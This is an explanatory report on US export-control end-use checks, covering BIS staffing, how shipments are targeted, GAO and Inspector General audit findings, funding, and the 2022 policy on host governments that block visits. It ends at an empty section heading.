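# End-use checks and post-shipment verification in dual-use export control

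## What end-use checks are and who carries them out

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign party to an export to confirm that the party is genuine, or that goods already shipped have reached it and that it uses them as declared. Governments make such visits because dual-use goods, software and technology have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that shapes turbine blades for a power station can also shape them for a fighter engine, and a server that runs a bank's chatbot can also run a weapons simulation. Banning all such exports would block a great deal of ordinary trade, so governments license many of them and then have to find out whether buyers use them as promised.

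Two US departments share responsibility for end-use checks. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses commercial arms exports and runs its own checks through a program called Blue Lantern. In March 2020, State transferred responsibility for exports of most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms to Commerce, so some of the best evidence on how Commerce conducts its checks concerns firearms. This evidence comes from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

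### What a license covers

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a rack of AI servers to a data center in Malaysia, and the sale needs a license (many exports under the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, do not). The manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describing the rack, the company that will run it and the work it will do. Under *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on license applications, the license authorizes the export of that item, for that end use, among those parties. BIS can add conditions, such as barring the data center from reselling the servers without permission. The license also caps the quantity and dollar value, and normally lasts four years.

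The exporter must tell the data center in writing which conditions it must meet. BIS relies on what the applicant has told it, and a false statement or a concealed material fact voids the license from the day it was issued.

The description can also become outdated lawfully. If the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that takes final delivery, changes its address within the same country, the exporter doesn't need a replacement license and doesn't have to notify BIS. Unless a license condition forbade it, the data center company could move from Johor to Penang before delivery, and the license would still show Johor. An officer who finds an empty hall at the licensed address therefore has reason to ask questions, but the empty hall alone doesn't establish a violation.

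### Diversion and the three questions

Diversion means redirecting an exported item to a user, place or use that the license or the regulations did not authorize. The Malaysian company could ship the rack on to China, which is a reexport under the EAR, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another. It could also sell the rack to a firm across town, or divert it without moving it by switching it from commercial hosting to military research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines a change of end user or end use within one foreign country as an in-country transfer.

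The exporting state knows most about the first leg of a shipment's journey. US exporters declare their shipments electronically as the goods leave the country. If one foreign firm later resells the goods to another, they cross no US border, so no such declaration is made. Any record of the resale is held by a foreign customs service or by the firms themselves, and a firm that intends to divert goods has an incentive to keep misleading records.

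In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers made by the US company Super Micro to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. A cut-out company poses as the buyer to hide the real one. If the charges are right, a license file or shipping record that ended in Southeast Asia would not have shown where the servers went.

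An end-use check on a server rack can try to establish where the rack is, who holds it, and what the holder uses it for. An officer in the server hall can confirm the location by matching serial numbers to the shipping papers. Establishing who holds the rack requires contracts, invoices and company records, since the firm named at the site may have leased the equipment to someone else. Use is the hardest to establish. A server training a model for a hospital looks the same as one training a model for an army, and a customer in another country can rent the computing power over the internet without the hardware being moved. Whether that rental breaks the license depends on the end uses and conditions written into it, which an inspector cannot learn by examining the server.

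Officials may visit the purchaser, an intermediary, the ultimate consignee or the end user, and the choice also affects what they can learn. GAO gives the example of a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. A check there might confirm that the forwarder passes goods on properly without establishing where they ended up.

### Checks before and after shipment

BIS conducts a pre-license check while it is considering an application, to verify that the recipient is who it claims to be, that it is reliable, and that the application describes it accurately. For the Malaysian rack, an officer might check whether the data center exists, whether it has enough floor space and electrical power for the servers it has ordered, and whether it has customers who would need them. The rack has not shipped yet, so the visit cannot show where it ends up or how anyone uses it. The advantage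 of checking this early is that BIS can still refuse the license.

If the end user or the government of the country where a pre-license check would take place prevents the check, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes that into account in deciding the application. BIS ordinarily has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. The days a pre-license check takes do not count toward the 90, provided that officials request the check promptly and conduct it through government channels.

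A post-shipment verification takes place after export. *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes its purpose as confirming that the items were lawfully received and used. It can cover licensed exports, exports that needed no license, and exports made under a license exception, which is a standing permission in the Export Administration Regulations for certain shipments. This breadth is useful because a diverter may well prefer goods that can be exported without applying for a license. Post-shipment verifications now make up nearly all end-use checks, accounting for 1,786 of the 1,840 that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. Their drawback is that they find problems too late to stop the export.

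### US rules abroad, without police powers

The EAR apply to US-origin items wherever they are, so a Malaysian company that resells the rack two years later still needs any authorization the rules require. Under the foreign direct product rules, the EAR also cover certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. This matters for AI servers because so many of their chips come from Taiwan. Voetelink (2023) points out in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that these rules can apply to goods with no US content, traded between foreign parties, that never touch US territory. He warns that the rules may infringe the sovereignty of other states.

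Even when a state's export rules cover goods abroad, international law does not allow it to exercise police powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. Within the United States, the Commerce Department has such powers. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lists authority to search for and seize controlled items, execute warrants and make arrests. It lists pre-license inspections and post-shipment verifications separately, and allows investigations outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law". The EAR add that BIS officials abroad will act with due care and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host country's laws.

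In practice, an officer at the Malaysian data center depends on the company's cooperation. If the manager refuses to unlock the server hall, the officer cannot force the door, seize the rack or compel anyone to testify. BIS can, however, restrict the company's future trade. It can count the refusal against the company when it reviews the next license application, and it can revoke existing licenses without notice.

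### The people

An export compliance specialist, an analyst in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, chooses whom to visit based on shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. Someone else normally makes the visit.

An export control officer usually carries out the check. This is a BIS officer posted at a US embassy or consulate with responsibility for a region. BIS has eleven of these positions, with two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. The officer in Singapore would check the rack. That officer's area also includes Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page for the post. Export control officers made about 88% of all checks in fiscal 2025. BIS prefers to use them because they know both the EAR and the local area.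 One officer told GAO that familiarity with local business practices and trade flows had helped in spotting suspicious transactions.

GAO found that BIS gave new officers no training specific to the job. BIS officials described a week or two of shadowing an outgoing or former officer, but all four officers GAO interviewed said they had not overlapped with their predecessors. The handbook and written procedures dated from 2016. BIS replied that most recruits have investigative experience and have already made checks as traveling agents, though this reply is less convincing for recruits from outside the bureau.

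Where no officer has responsibility, BIS can send a Sentinel team of special agents based in the United States, who spend about two weeks abroad making a series of visits. The agents know the law and how to investigate, but they generally do not know the country. BIS wants a pre-license check done within 14 days of the request, but a Sentinel trip takes weeks to arrange and usually happens between May and September, after Congress has provided the year's money. The teams therefore do almost only post-shipment verifications.

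When a pre-license check is urgent and the country has no export control officer, embassy staff carry it out. BIS asks a commercial officer from the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that promotes US exports, or, if none is available, a State Department diplomat. BIS officials told GAO that they request these checks as a "favor", without a formal agreement. The embassy staff know the country but generally have no background in criminal investigation. At least twice, local ITA employees, who were foreign nationals, conducted firearms checks on their own, contrary to BIS policy. The BIS and ITA personnel whom GAO interviewed had not known of it.

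Commercial officers also have a conflict of interest. Their job is to help US companies sell, and an unfavorable check can stop a sale. An officer might introduce a US gun maker to a local distributor, receive credit for promoting exports, and then have to judge whether that distributor is trustworthy. GAO found that ITA officers conducted 14 checks on firearms and related items in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the officer who conducted or helped with the check was also the country's representative for the SHOT Show, a US firearms trade fair, and had to recruit foreign buyers to attend. In two cases, the officer registered the end users as delegates to the fair while completing the checks on them. Neither agency had guidance on how to keep the two duties separate.

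The 14 checks were only about 5% of the firearms total, and the finding does not apply directly to a rack in Malaysia, where an export control officer is available. But most of the 14 were pre-license checks, on which a license depends, and in six of the ten countries concerned, ITA officers had done all the firearms checks. Export control officers are not wholly insulated from trade promotion either. BIS places them abroad by detailing them to ITA, and one told GAO about helping to coordinate and accompany delegations to the same trade fair.

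### The five steps of a check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) divides a check into five steps. The auditors had to assemble the sequence from interviews with the specialists because BIS had no written procedure covering the whole process. The steps for the Malaysian rack are as follows.

1. Targeting. A specialist picks out the shipment as high-risk, decides that it merits a check and submits the choice to a supervisor for approval.
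2. Scheduling. The specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the data center or both, and the officer in Singapore arranges the visit through the US embassy and the host government.
3. Inspection. The officer visits the data center, looks for the rack, collects evidence and sends the documents to the specialist.
4. Documentation. Within five days of the check the specialist enters the results in BIS's case system with a recommended rating. A supervisor, who has not seen the site, makes the final decision on the rating and closes the check.
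5. Reporting. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list. Depending on the rating, the specialist also opens an investigative lead or nominates the company for the Unverified List, the public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy a check could not confirm.

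## Choosing which shipments to check

US exporters recorded almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. The following year, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide, in 73 countries. An officer abroad will discover that a server is missing only if a specialist has selected that shipment for a check, so the program's value depends heavily on how specialists choose shipments.

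### How specialists pick a target

Every year BIS issues a targeting strategy, the *End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines*. It covers exports with and without a license and prioritizes dual-use items, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Specialists then search their records for transactions that fit the strategy.

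For a rack of AI servers bound for a data center in Malaysia, the shipping record would show the sender, the recipient and the exporter's declared value. The license file would show what the data center promised to do with the servers. An intelligence report might link one of the data center's directors to a Chinese military supplier. Each record could look harmless alone, but a specialist who put them together might notice that a company with no history of buying servers had ordered a large number, and that its director had a second business across the border.

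For Russia, specialists instead look for shipments to third countries from which the goods could be sent on. Since February 2022, BIS has had a policy of denying applications to export sensitive items to Russia, so a Russian buyer has good reason to order through a company in another country rather than apply. In July 2023, BIS and its counterparts in the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a list of 38 items that Russia wants for its weapons programs, and by February 2024 the list had grown to 50. A specialist can search export records for those items and then look for unlikely buyers.

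Other offices in BIS also pass on names of companies flagged in intelligence reports. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist asks the exporter for the license, the invoice, the air waybill and, if possible, photographs of the goods, so the officer knows what to look for.

### Before or after shipment

BIS has almost doubled its yearly checks since fiscal 2020, but it makes fewer of them before shipment. The 2020 and 2021 figures below come from a summary of BIS's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The figure for 2022 and 2023 is the count that the Inspector General's auditors found in BIS's case system. The 2024 figure comes from the findings in the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill to add export control officers, and includes only the checks that those officers made.

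| Fiscal year | Checks | Countries | Pre-license | Post-shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 987 | 37 | 74 | 913 |
| 2021 | 1,030 | 49 | 120 | 910 |
| 2022 and 2023 together | 2,988 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | over 1,400 | 60 | – | – |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | 54 | 1,786 |

Pre-license checks fell from about 12% of the total in 2021 to 3% in 2025. A drop in license applications explains only part of the fall. BIS made one pre-license check for every 345 of the 41,446 applications it processed in fiscal 2021, and one for every 565 of the roughly 30,500 it processed in calendar 2025.

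One reason to check exports after shipment is that most are shipped without a license application. In fiscal 2021, goods shipped under a BIS license made up 0.4% of US exports by value, and goods shipped under a license exception made up another 0.9%.

A pre-license check is easier to justify when the buyer is unfamiliar and losing a single shipment would do lasting harm. If a new company in Johor orders a hundred racks of AI servers and sends them to China within a month, a visit in the third month can establish only that they are gone. If a customer buys a few machine parts every quarter, BIS can wait to check until after a delivery, because it can still stop the next one if it finds a problem. By that reasoning, advanced AI servers are among the goods that most warrant pre-license checks, but with 54 such checks a year for all goods and all countries, very few can be for AI servers.

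### What the auditors found about targeting

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published an audit of how BIS used end-use checks to enforce its controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Of the 2,988 checks in those two years, 676 mainly concerned these two countries. The auditors interviewed all eight specialists responsible for choosing the checks and found that they worked in different ways.

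Most of the eight specialists did not say whether they used the annual targeting strategy, and one was not familiar with it. The auditors concluded that most either did not know of the strategy or did not use it. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because specialists who did not mention the strategy in an interview may still have used it. There is clearer evidence that their methods differed. Some checked whether the companies in a transaction had broken the rules before or were barred from receiving certain goods, while others did not mention doing so consistently. The strategy does not specify how far back to search, and one specialist searched transactions that were 12 months old while another went back as far as 5 years.

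Goods shipped last year are easier to find, and a bad result is more likely to affect a buyer who is still ordering. A five-year search covers the whole life of a normal license and can reveal a slow pattern of purchases. But nobody had chosen between the two periods, so whether a three-year-old shipment could be picked for a visit depended on which specialist was looking.

The search was mostly manual, and a senior BIS official compared it to "finding a needle in a haystack". Specialists ran queries in several export databases, copied the results into spreadsheets and compared them by eye. BIS's case system was built to track investigations and could not merge data from different sources, flag risky shipments or produce a list of candidates. Some new specialists lacked clearance to query certain databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had pulled for them.

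None of the specialists carried out a risk assessment for their region or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. The missing records may do more damage over time, because without them BIS has the results of thousands of checks but little means of learning which warning signs predict a bad result. If a specialist writes down that she chose a company because it was three months old and shared an address with a freight forwarder, BIS can later count how often checks on companies with those two signs had a bad result. Supervisors could not easily make up for the missing records. They told the auditors that they reviewed entries for accuracy, but did not mention checking whether the choices matched the bureau's priorities.

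The auditors' office had reported similar faults in March 2020, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a rush of new sanctions. Specialists were using different methods, some checks did not fit the targeting criteria, and BIS was not regularly screening unlicensed exports for barred parties. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data in the case system and gave specialists little help in finding risky shipments. BIS cited workload for some of the lapses in follow-up that the auditors found after the invasion.

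In its March 2026 reply, BIS again agreed to define a method, require records of the analysis and train its staff. It declined to commission a study of what automation would cost, saying that work on better analytical tools was already under way, "pending available funding". The auditors accepted that as meeting their purpose.

### How much of the trade BIS checks

A second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), compares post-shipment verifications with all recorded exports to China and Hong Kong. The last column of the table below restates the audit's percentages as odds.

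| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Share | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |
| Five years | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 |

Both audits describe the coverage as "less than 1 percent", but in 2024 it was only about 0.01 percent. The real figure is slightly lower, because the table counts all 642 verifications that BIS approved, and officers never carried out at least 23 of them. The export totals come from raw, unpublished government customs data, so they are best read as approximate.

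In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS objected to comparing the number of checks with all US exports. It argued that the vast majority of those exports fall outside its jurisdiction, that others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a visit, and that many have nothing to do with Russia. The share of exports checked is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

The point about risk is a good one. Export control officers have little reason to inspect goods such as soybeans, so BIS could check a low share of all trade and still check a high share of the trade that matters. The point about jurisdiction is weaker, because although other agencies control some exports, BIS can check most ordinary commercial goods, including those that need no license. If only 1 in 100 of the exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024 were worth checking, BIS would have chosen 174 out of about 17,900,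 or roughly 1%, which is a hundred times the share in the table. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the 17,900 were diverted.

The auditors had asked BIS to work out how many checks of high-risk shipments would be enough. BIS refused, saying that the number depends on the administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an arbitrary target would lead staff to rush visits to meet it. The auditors called this reply nonresponsive. They pointed out that BIS already sets a target for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and argued that a shortage of officers makes it more important to know where they are most needed. The auditors' argument is stronger, because they asked for an estimate of need, which BIS could make without turning it into a quota for individual officers.

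BIS also pointed out that almost 20% of its 676 Russia and Belarus checks came back either unfavorable, meaning that officers saw signs of a violation, or unverified, meaning that they could not complete the check. Only 38, or under 6%, were unfavorable, and 94 were unverified. Even so, the yearly figures give some support to BIS's choices and to doing more checks. The number of checks rose from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in 2023, and the share that came back unfavorable or unverified rose from 18% to 20%. If the specialists had already picked out most of the suspicious shipments in the first year, the checks added in the second year should have gone mostly to harmless ones and lowered that share. Diversion to Russia may itself have grown in the meantime, so the comparison is only suggestive.

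### The chance of catching a diverter

A short calculation shows how much depends on targeting. Let p be the chance that BIS picks a given diverted shipment for a check. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If a smuggling network diverts k shipments, and BIS picks each of them or passes it over independently of the rest, the chance that all k escape is (1 − p)^k. The chance that BIS picks at least one is therefore

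1 − (1 − p)^k.

If BIS had chosen shipments at random from all exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024, each shipment's chance of being picked would have been 174 in 1,786,369, or about 0.01%. A network that diverted 100 shipments would have faced a chance of about 1% that BIS picked at least one of them.

Specialists use searches to choose shipments instead of picking them at random. Suppose these searches make a diverted shipment 50 times more likely than the average shipment to end up on the list. Then p is about 0.005, and the chance of picking at least one of the 100 diverted shipments rises to about 39%. The table gives the results for networks of different sizes.

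| Diverted shipments (k) | Random choice | 10 times likelier | 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 62% | 99% |

If shipments were chosen at random, BIS would need about 12,300 checks in China and Hong Kong alone to have an even chance of picking at least one shipment in 100. That is nearly seven times the number it did worldwide in fiscal 2025. With the 50-fold advantage it would need about 250, close to the 238 it approved there in 2023.

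BIS objects to comparing the number of checks with all exports, and the same formula can account for this objection. If every diverted shipment belongs to the 1% of exports that deserve attention, and specialists choose at random within that 1%, a diverted shipment is 100 times as likely as the average export to be visited. The chance that at least one of 100 diverted shipments is visited is then about 62%. The right denominator therefore depends on how well BIS can tell risky exports from safe ones.

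The formula rests on several assumptions, and most of them flatter BIS:

- An officer who visits always recognizes a diversion. If officers missed half, the 39% would drop to about 22%.
- BIS carries out every check it approves, which it did not.
- The diversion has already happened by the time of the visit. A buyer who waits for the officer to leave before moving the goods escapes.
- All diverted shipments have the same chance of selection. A careful smuggler would split orders, use clean companies and describe the goods blandly, which lowers p for exactly the shipments that BIS most wants to find.

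Two further simplifications matter less or have the opposite effect. Since specialists may look back several years, some of the 174 checks in 2024 concerned older exports, so p is closer to a yearly rate of checking than to the share of that year's exports that were checked. Officers also visit companies rather than individual shipments, so if all 100 shipments went to one warehouse, a check on any of them could expose the rest.

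The size of a network also depends on what it moves. One that smuggles cheap microchips in small parcels may need thousands of shipments and will struggle to evade even moderately good targeting. One that moves AI servers can fit a great deal of computing power into a few large consignments. Large consignments are more conspicuous, which should raise p, but at k = 10, BIS would have an even chance only if specialists made a diverted shipment about 690 times more likely than average to be picked.

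Nobody knows the true multiple for BIS. It is the rate of diversion among the shipments that specialists choose divided by the rate among all shipments, and BIS has only the first of these. BIS could estimate the second with random checks, but it would need many of them. If 1 export in 1,000 were diverted, BIS would have to make 1,000 random checks, more than half the checks it makes in a year, to expect to find a single case. A smaller experiment would confine the random checks to one narrow class of goods, such as servers with advanced AI chips, where diversion is probably more common and each case matters more.

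### Officers and money

During the audited period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one export control analyst in ten locations, three of which it had opened in 2022. BIS told the auditors that the size of this staff and the money for trips by US-based agents limited how much it could check. If there were still 11 officers in fiscal 2025, they averaged close to 150 checks each that year, about three a week, while also advising companies and dealing with foreign governments.

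GAO calculated that funding for BIS as a whole roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of the latest money went to a new office for information technology supply chains and to the response to Russia. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan and worked out its staffing needs each year as part of its budget request. BIS has likewise refused to estimate how many checks would be enough.

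Funding has since been uneven. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had appropriated, 10.5% of the bureau's budget. Less than three months later, the administration requested a large increase, to $303 million for fiscal 2026, which would have raised the number of export control officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. Congress did set aside money for hiring more officers, and BIS describes 2026 as a year of major growth in enforcement staff.

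The administration has asked for $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler did not say how many of the 25 are export control officers.

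Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS imposed or helped to obtain about $324 million in penalties in 2025, well above the $122 million that its enforcement unit received for fiscal 2026. But the argument applies better to investigators in the United States than to officers abroad. The largest recent penalties fell on established companies such as Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which have assets and want to keep trading. An officer who finds an empty office in Hong Kong may stop the next shipment but is unlikely to bring in a fine.

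Forty more officials overseas would add about 6,000 checks a year if they all worked at the pace of the present officers, bringing the total to more than four times its present level. If checks in China and Hong Kong also rose fourfold, and targeting stayed 50 times better than chance, the probability of picking at least one of 100 diverted shipments would rise from 39% to about 86%. But host governments would have to admit the officers, and China in particular may not. The specialists would also have to find four times as many good targets. If haste reduced their advantage over chance from 50 times to 10, the probability would be about 32%, lower than before the expansion. The request includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, but money for officers will help more if better search tools arrive at the same time.

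Congress has not yet enacted any of this funding. On May 13, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill with the full $450 million (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026; *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*). The Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft on November 12 with $414.2 million for BIS (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, 2026). Government funding runs out on December 11. Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that Congress will most likely pass another stopgap, perhaps lasting until February or March. A stopgap normally continues existing funding levels, so the expansion will have to wait unless Congress makes an exception for BIS.

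The Export Controls Enforcement Act, which Representative Kamlager-Dove introduced in July 2025, would require the Commerce Department to station at least 20 export control officers abroad for five years, under a director responsible for covering every region of the world. The bill was referred to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The officers would also help identify the best targets for checks, a task that now falls mainly to the specialists. Twenty was nearly double the number of officers when the bill was introduced. The administration now wants well over 20, but a legal minimum would be harder to cut than an annual budget.

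## Getting permission to inspect in another country

An export control officer needs the company's consent to inspect exported goods abroad and, in many countries, the government's prior agreement to the visit. Agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have no police powers abroad, and GAO noted in a January 2004 report that they cannot conduct investigations while verifying shipments. They can ask questions, look at what the company shows them and read the papers it chooses to hand over.

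### What a company or a government can refuse

A company can obstruct a check by turning the officer away, ignoring messages, or admitting the officer to the front office but not the server hall. Sometimes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot find the company. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes checks that failed because the company was not at the address on the export documents and BIS could not reach it by telephone or email.

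A host government has other ways to obstruct a check, most of which do not look like a refusal. The same rule mentions agencies that do not answer a request, that act to prevent scheduling, or that will not schedule the visit in good time. A government can also accept visits in principle but restrict them. In 2003, US officials told GAO that China limited the number of checks each year and India was keeping agents out of some facilities.

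In China the Ministry of Commerce also takes part in the checks, so a Chinese company that wants a visit, perhaps because a US supplier is holding back an order until it has one, cannot arrange it alone. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a guide to the October 2022 rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls getting the ministry to participate "challenging to say the least". An engineer is also unlikely to mention a military customer to the officer while an official of his own government is in the room.

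### Why advance notice weakens a check

When BIS asks for consent, it has to name the company it wants to visit, and the company then has days or weeks to prepare. How much this warning helps a diverter depends on what the officer is trying to establish.

Even with advance notice of an inspection, the location of a large item is hard to fake. A company that sold its AI servers to a stranger six months ago would have to find the buyer and borrow them back, because substitutes would have the wrong serial numbers. Faking the location of portable goods is easier, since a firm that lent a thermal camera to an army unit can ask for it back for an afternoon. Notice also gives the company time to write a missing contract or invoice. Use is the easiest to disguise, because a data center can suspend a military customer's work for a day and resume it after the officer leaves.

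The request also reveals that US officials are interested in the company. A smuggling network that learns of the request can stop ordering through that company and set up another.

Officers need to give some notice, because if they arrive unannounced, the person with the keys or the shipping records may be away and the trip wasted. A few days would be enough to arrange an appointment, but the wait can grow to months if the host government is slow to reply.

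### The 2004 understanding with China

The Commerce Department began end-use checks in China after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing. It completed its 100th check in 2000, and most of those checks were on high-performance computers. But Chinese authorities frustrated US teams for years, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In September 2003, an official of China's Ministry of Commerce told GAO that the two governments were negotiating an arrangement to allow checks on a wider range of goods.

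The United States and China concluded an "end-use visit understanding" in April 2004 at the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular meeting of the two governments, and recorded it in an exchange of letters. According to the official summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), the understanding specifies procedures for the visits and lets the two sides consult about any problems. They also worked out a schedule of visits.

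That October, Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, said his teams were keeping to the schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. He also said that countries could expect more flexible licensing if they gave BIS the access it needed, but not if they denied it.

The schedule made the visits more dependable but also predictable. BIS would have seen a run of visits without a single diversion if Chinese buyers were keeping their promises, but it might have seen much the same if some were breaking them and had used the notice to prepare.

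In April 2006, both ministries reaffirmed that full implementation of the understanding was essential to civilian high-technology trade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2006). A year later, BIS revised the rules for end-user statements, which the Chinese ministry already issued. Under BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), exporters had to obtain a statement for any sale to China that needed a license and, for most goods, was worth more than $50,000. The statement gave BIS a Chinese government document about the buyer, but the ministry also learned of the sale before the goods left the United States.

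Neither the letters nor the statements gave BIS a way to compel a visit. If the ministry stopped scheduling visits, BIS could refuse licenses, but many US exports to China did not need a license.

### What GAO found in 2004

Three months before the understanding, GAO had concluded that post-shipment verification gave only "limited assurance" that buyers were using dual-use goods properly. It cited three reasons: inspectors had trouble getting access, officials often did not check whether buyers were obeying the license conditions, and the results had little influence on later licensing.

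GAO reviewed all 428 verifications the Commerce Department completed in fiscal 2000 to 2002 in "countries of concern," including China, India, Israel and Russia. Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for these countries, so it had checked about 6% of them. Officials rated 82% of the visits favorable, meaning the goods were in the right place and being used as declared.

Agents had little evidence for many of those ratings. In 62 of the favorable cases, or more than one in six, no agent had seen the goods. In 104 of the 428 visits, agents went to the importer's premises instead of the end user's, and they rated 57 of those visits favorable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, and the agents gave a favorable rating based on the company's word.

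Monitoring of license conditions was no better. GAO visited or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and nine reported that US officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. One Indian company produced its sales contract when asked for them. GAO recommended requiring exporters to tell end users the conditions in writing, as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now do.

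Commerce objected to GAO's conclusion. It argued that a verification shows where an item is and how the buyer is using it at one point in time, but cannot guarantee good behavior for the life of a license. It added that checks help officials judge the next application from the same buyer. GAO changed "little assurance" in its draft title to "limited" in the published one, but kept its findings. It noted that Commerce itself, in guidance from June 2000, had called these checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export.

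Commerce was right that a visit cannot establish what happens to the goods after the officer leaves, so a visit is worth very little if the officer does not see the goods while there. Commerce accepted this for the particular cases GAO had described, agreeing that they should not have had favorable ratings. Better access would not have solved this problem, since Russia had let in the agents who accepted the camera importer's word.

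### The two-step policy of October 2022

By 2022, the understanding with China no longer led to visits. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, later testified that before October of that year the Chinese government had not allowed a check "in over two years". Export Compliance Daily reported his testimony in *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*.

On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, issued a memorandum titled "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks". It set two 60-day deadlines. Two law firms' accounts of the memorandum, *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* (Akin Gump) and *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments* (Edwards, 2022), agree on both.

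1. BIS requests a check. The host government has 60 days to let BIS schedule and complete it.
2. If the government's inaction has prevented the check after 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the optics company on the Unverified List.
3. Once the company is on that list, another 60 days begin. If the government still has not allowed the check when they end, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, the public list of foreign parties to which exports need a license that is usually refused.

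When a deadline passes, the listing process begins, but the company is not listed automatically. The second period runs from the date a company is added to the Unverified List, so the Entity List process could begin a little over four months after the request. For companies already on the Unverified List because their government had prevented checks, the second period began on the day of the memorandum and ended on December 6.

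BIS amended the EAR on the same day to make the last step possible. Until then, the regulations did not expressly name a host government's lack of cooperation as a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. The amended text allows BIS to list a company that poses a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control", including a government's sustained refusal to allow a check.

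This policy penalizes companies for what their governments do. BIS justifies it by saying that it cannot rule out diversion by a company it has been unable to examine, no matter who is to blame for the missed check. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022), Axelrod described the purpose as preventing diversion that could harm national security. The policy also puts pressure on the government, because a company about to lose its American suppliers has a strong reason to lobby its ministry. This pressure can work only while the company still has US trade to lose.

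### What Unverified List status costs

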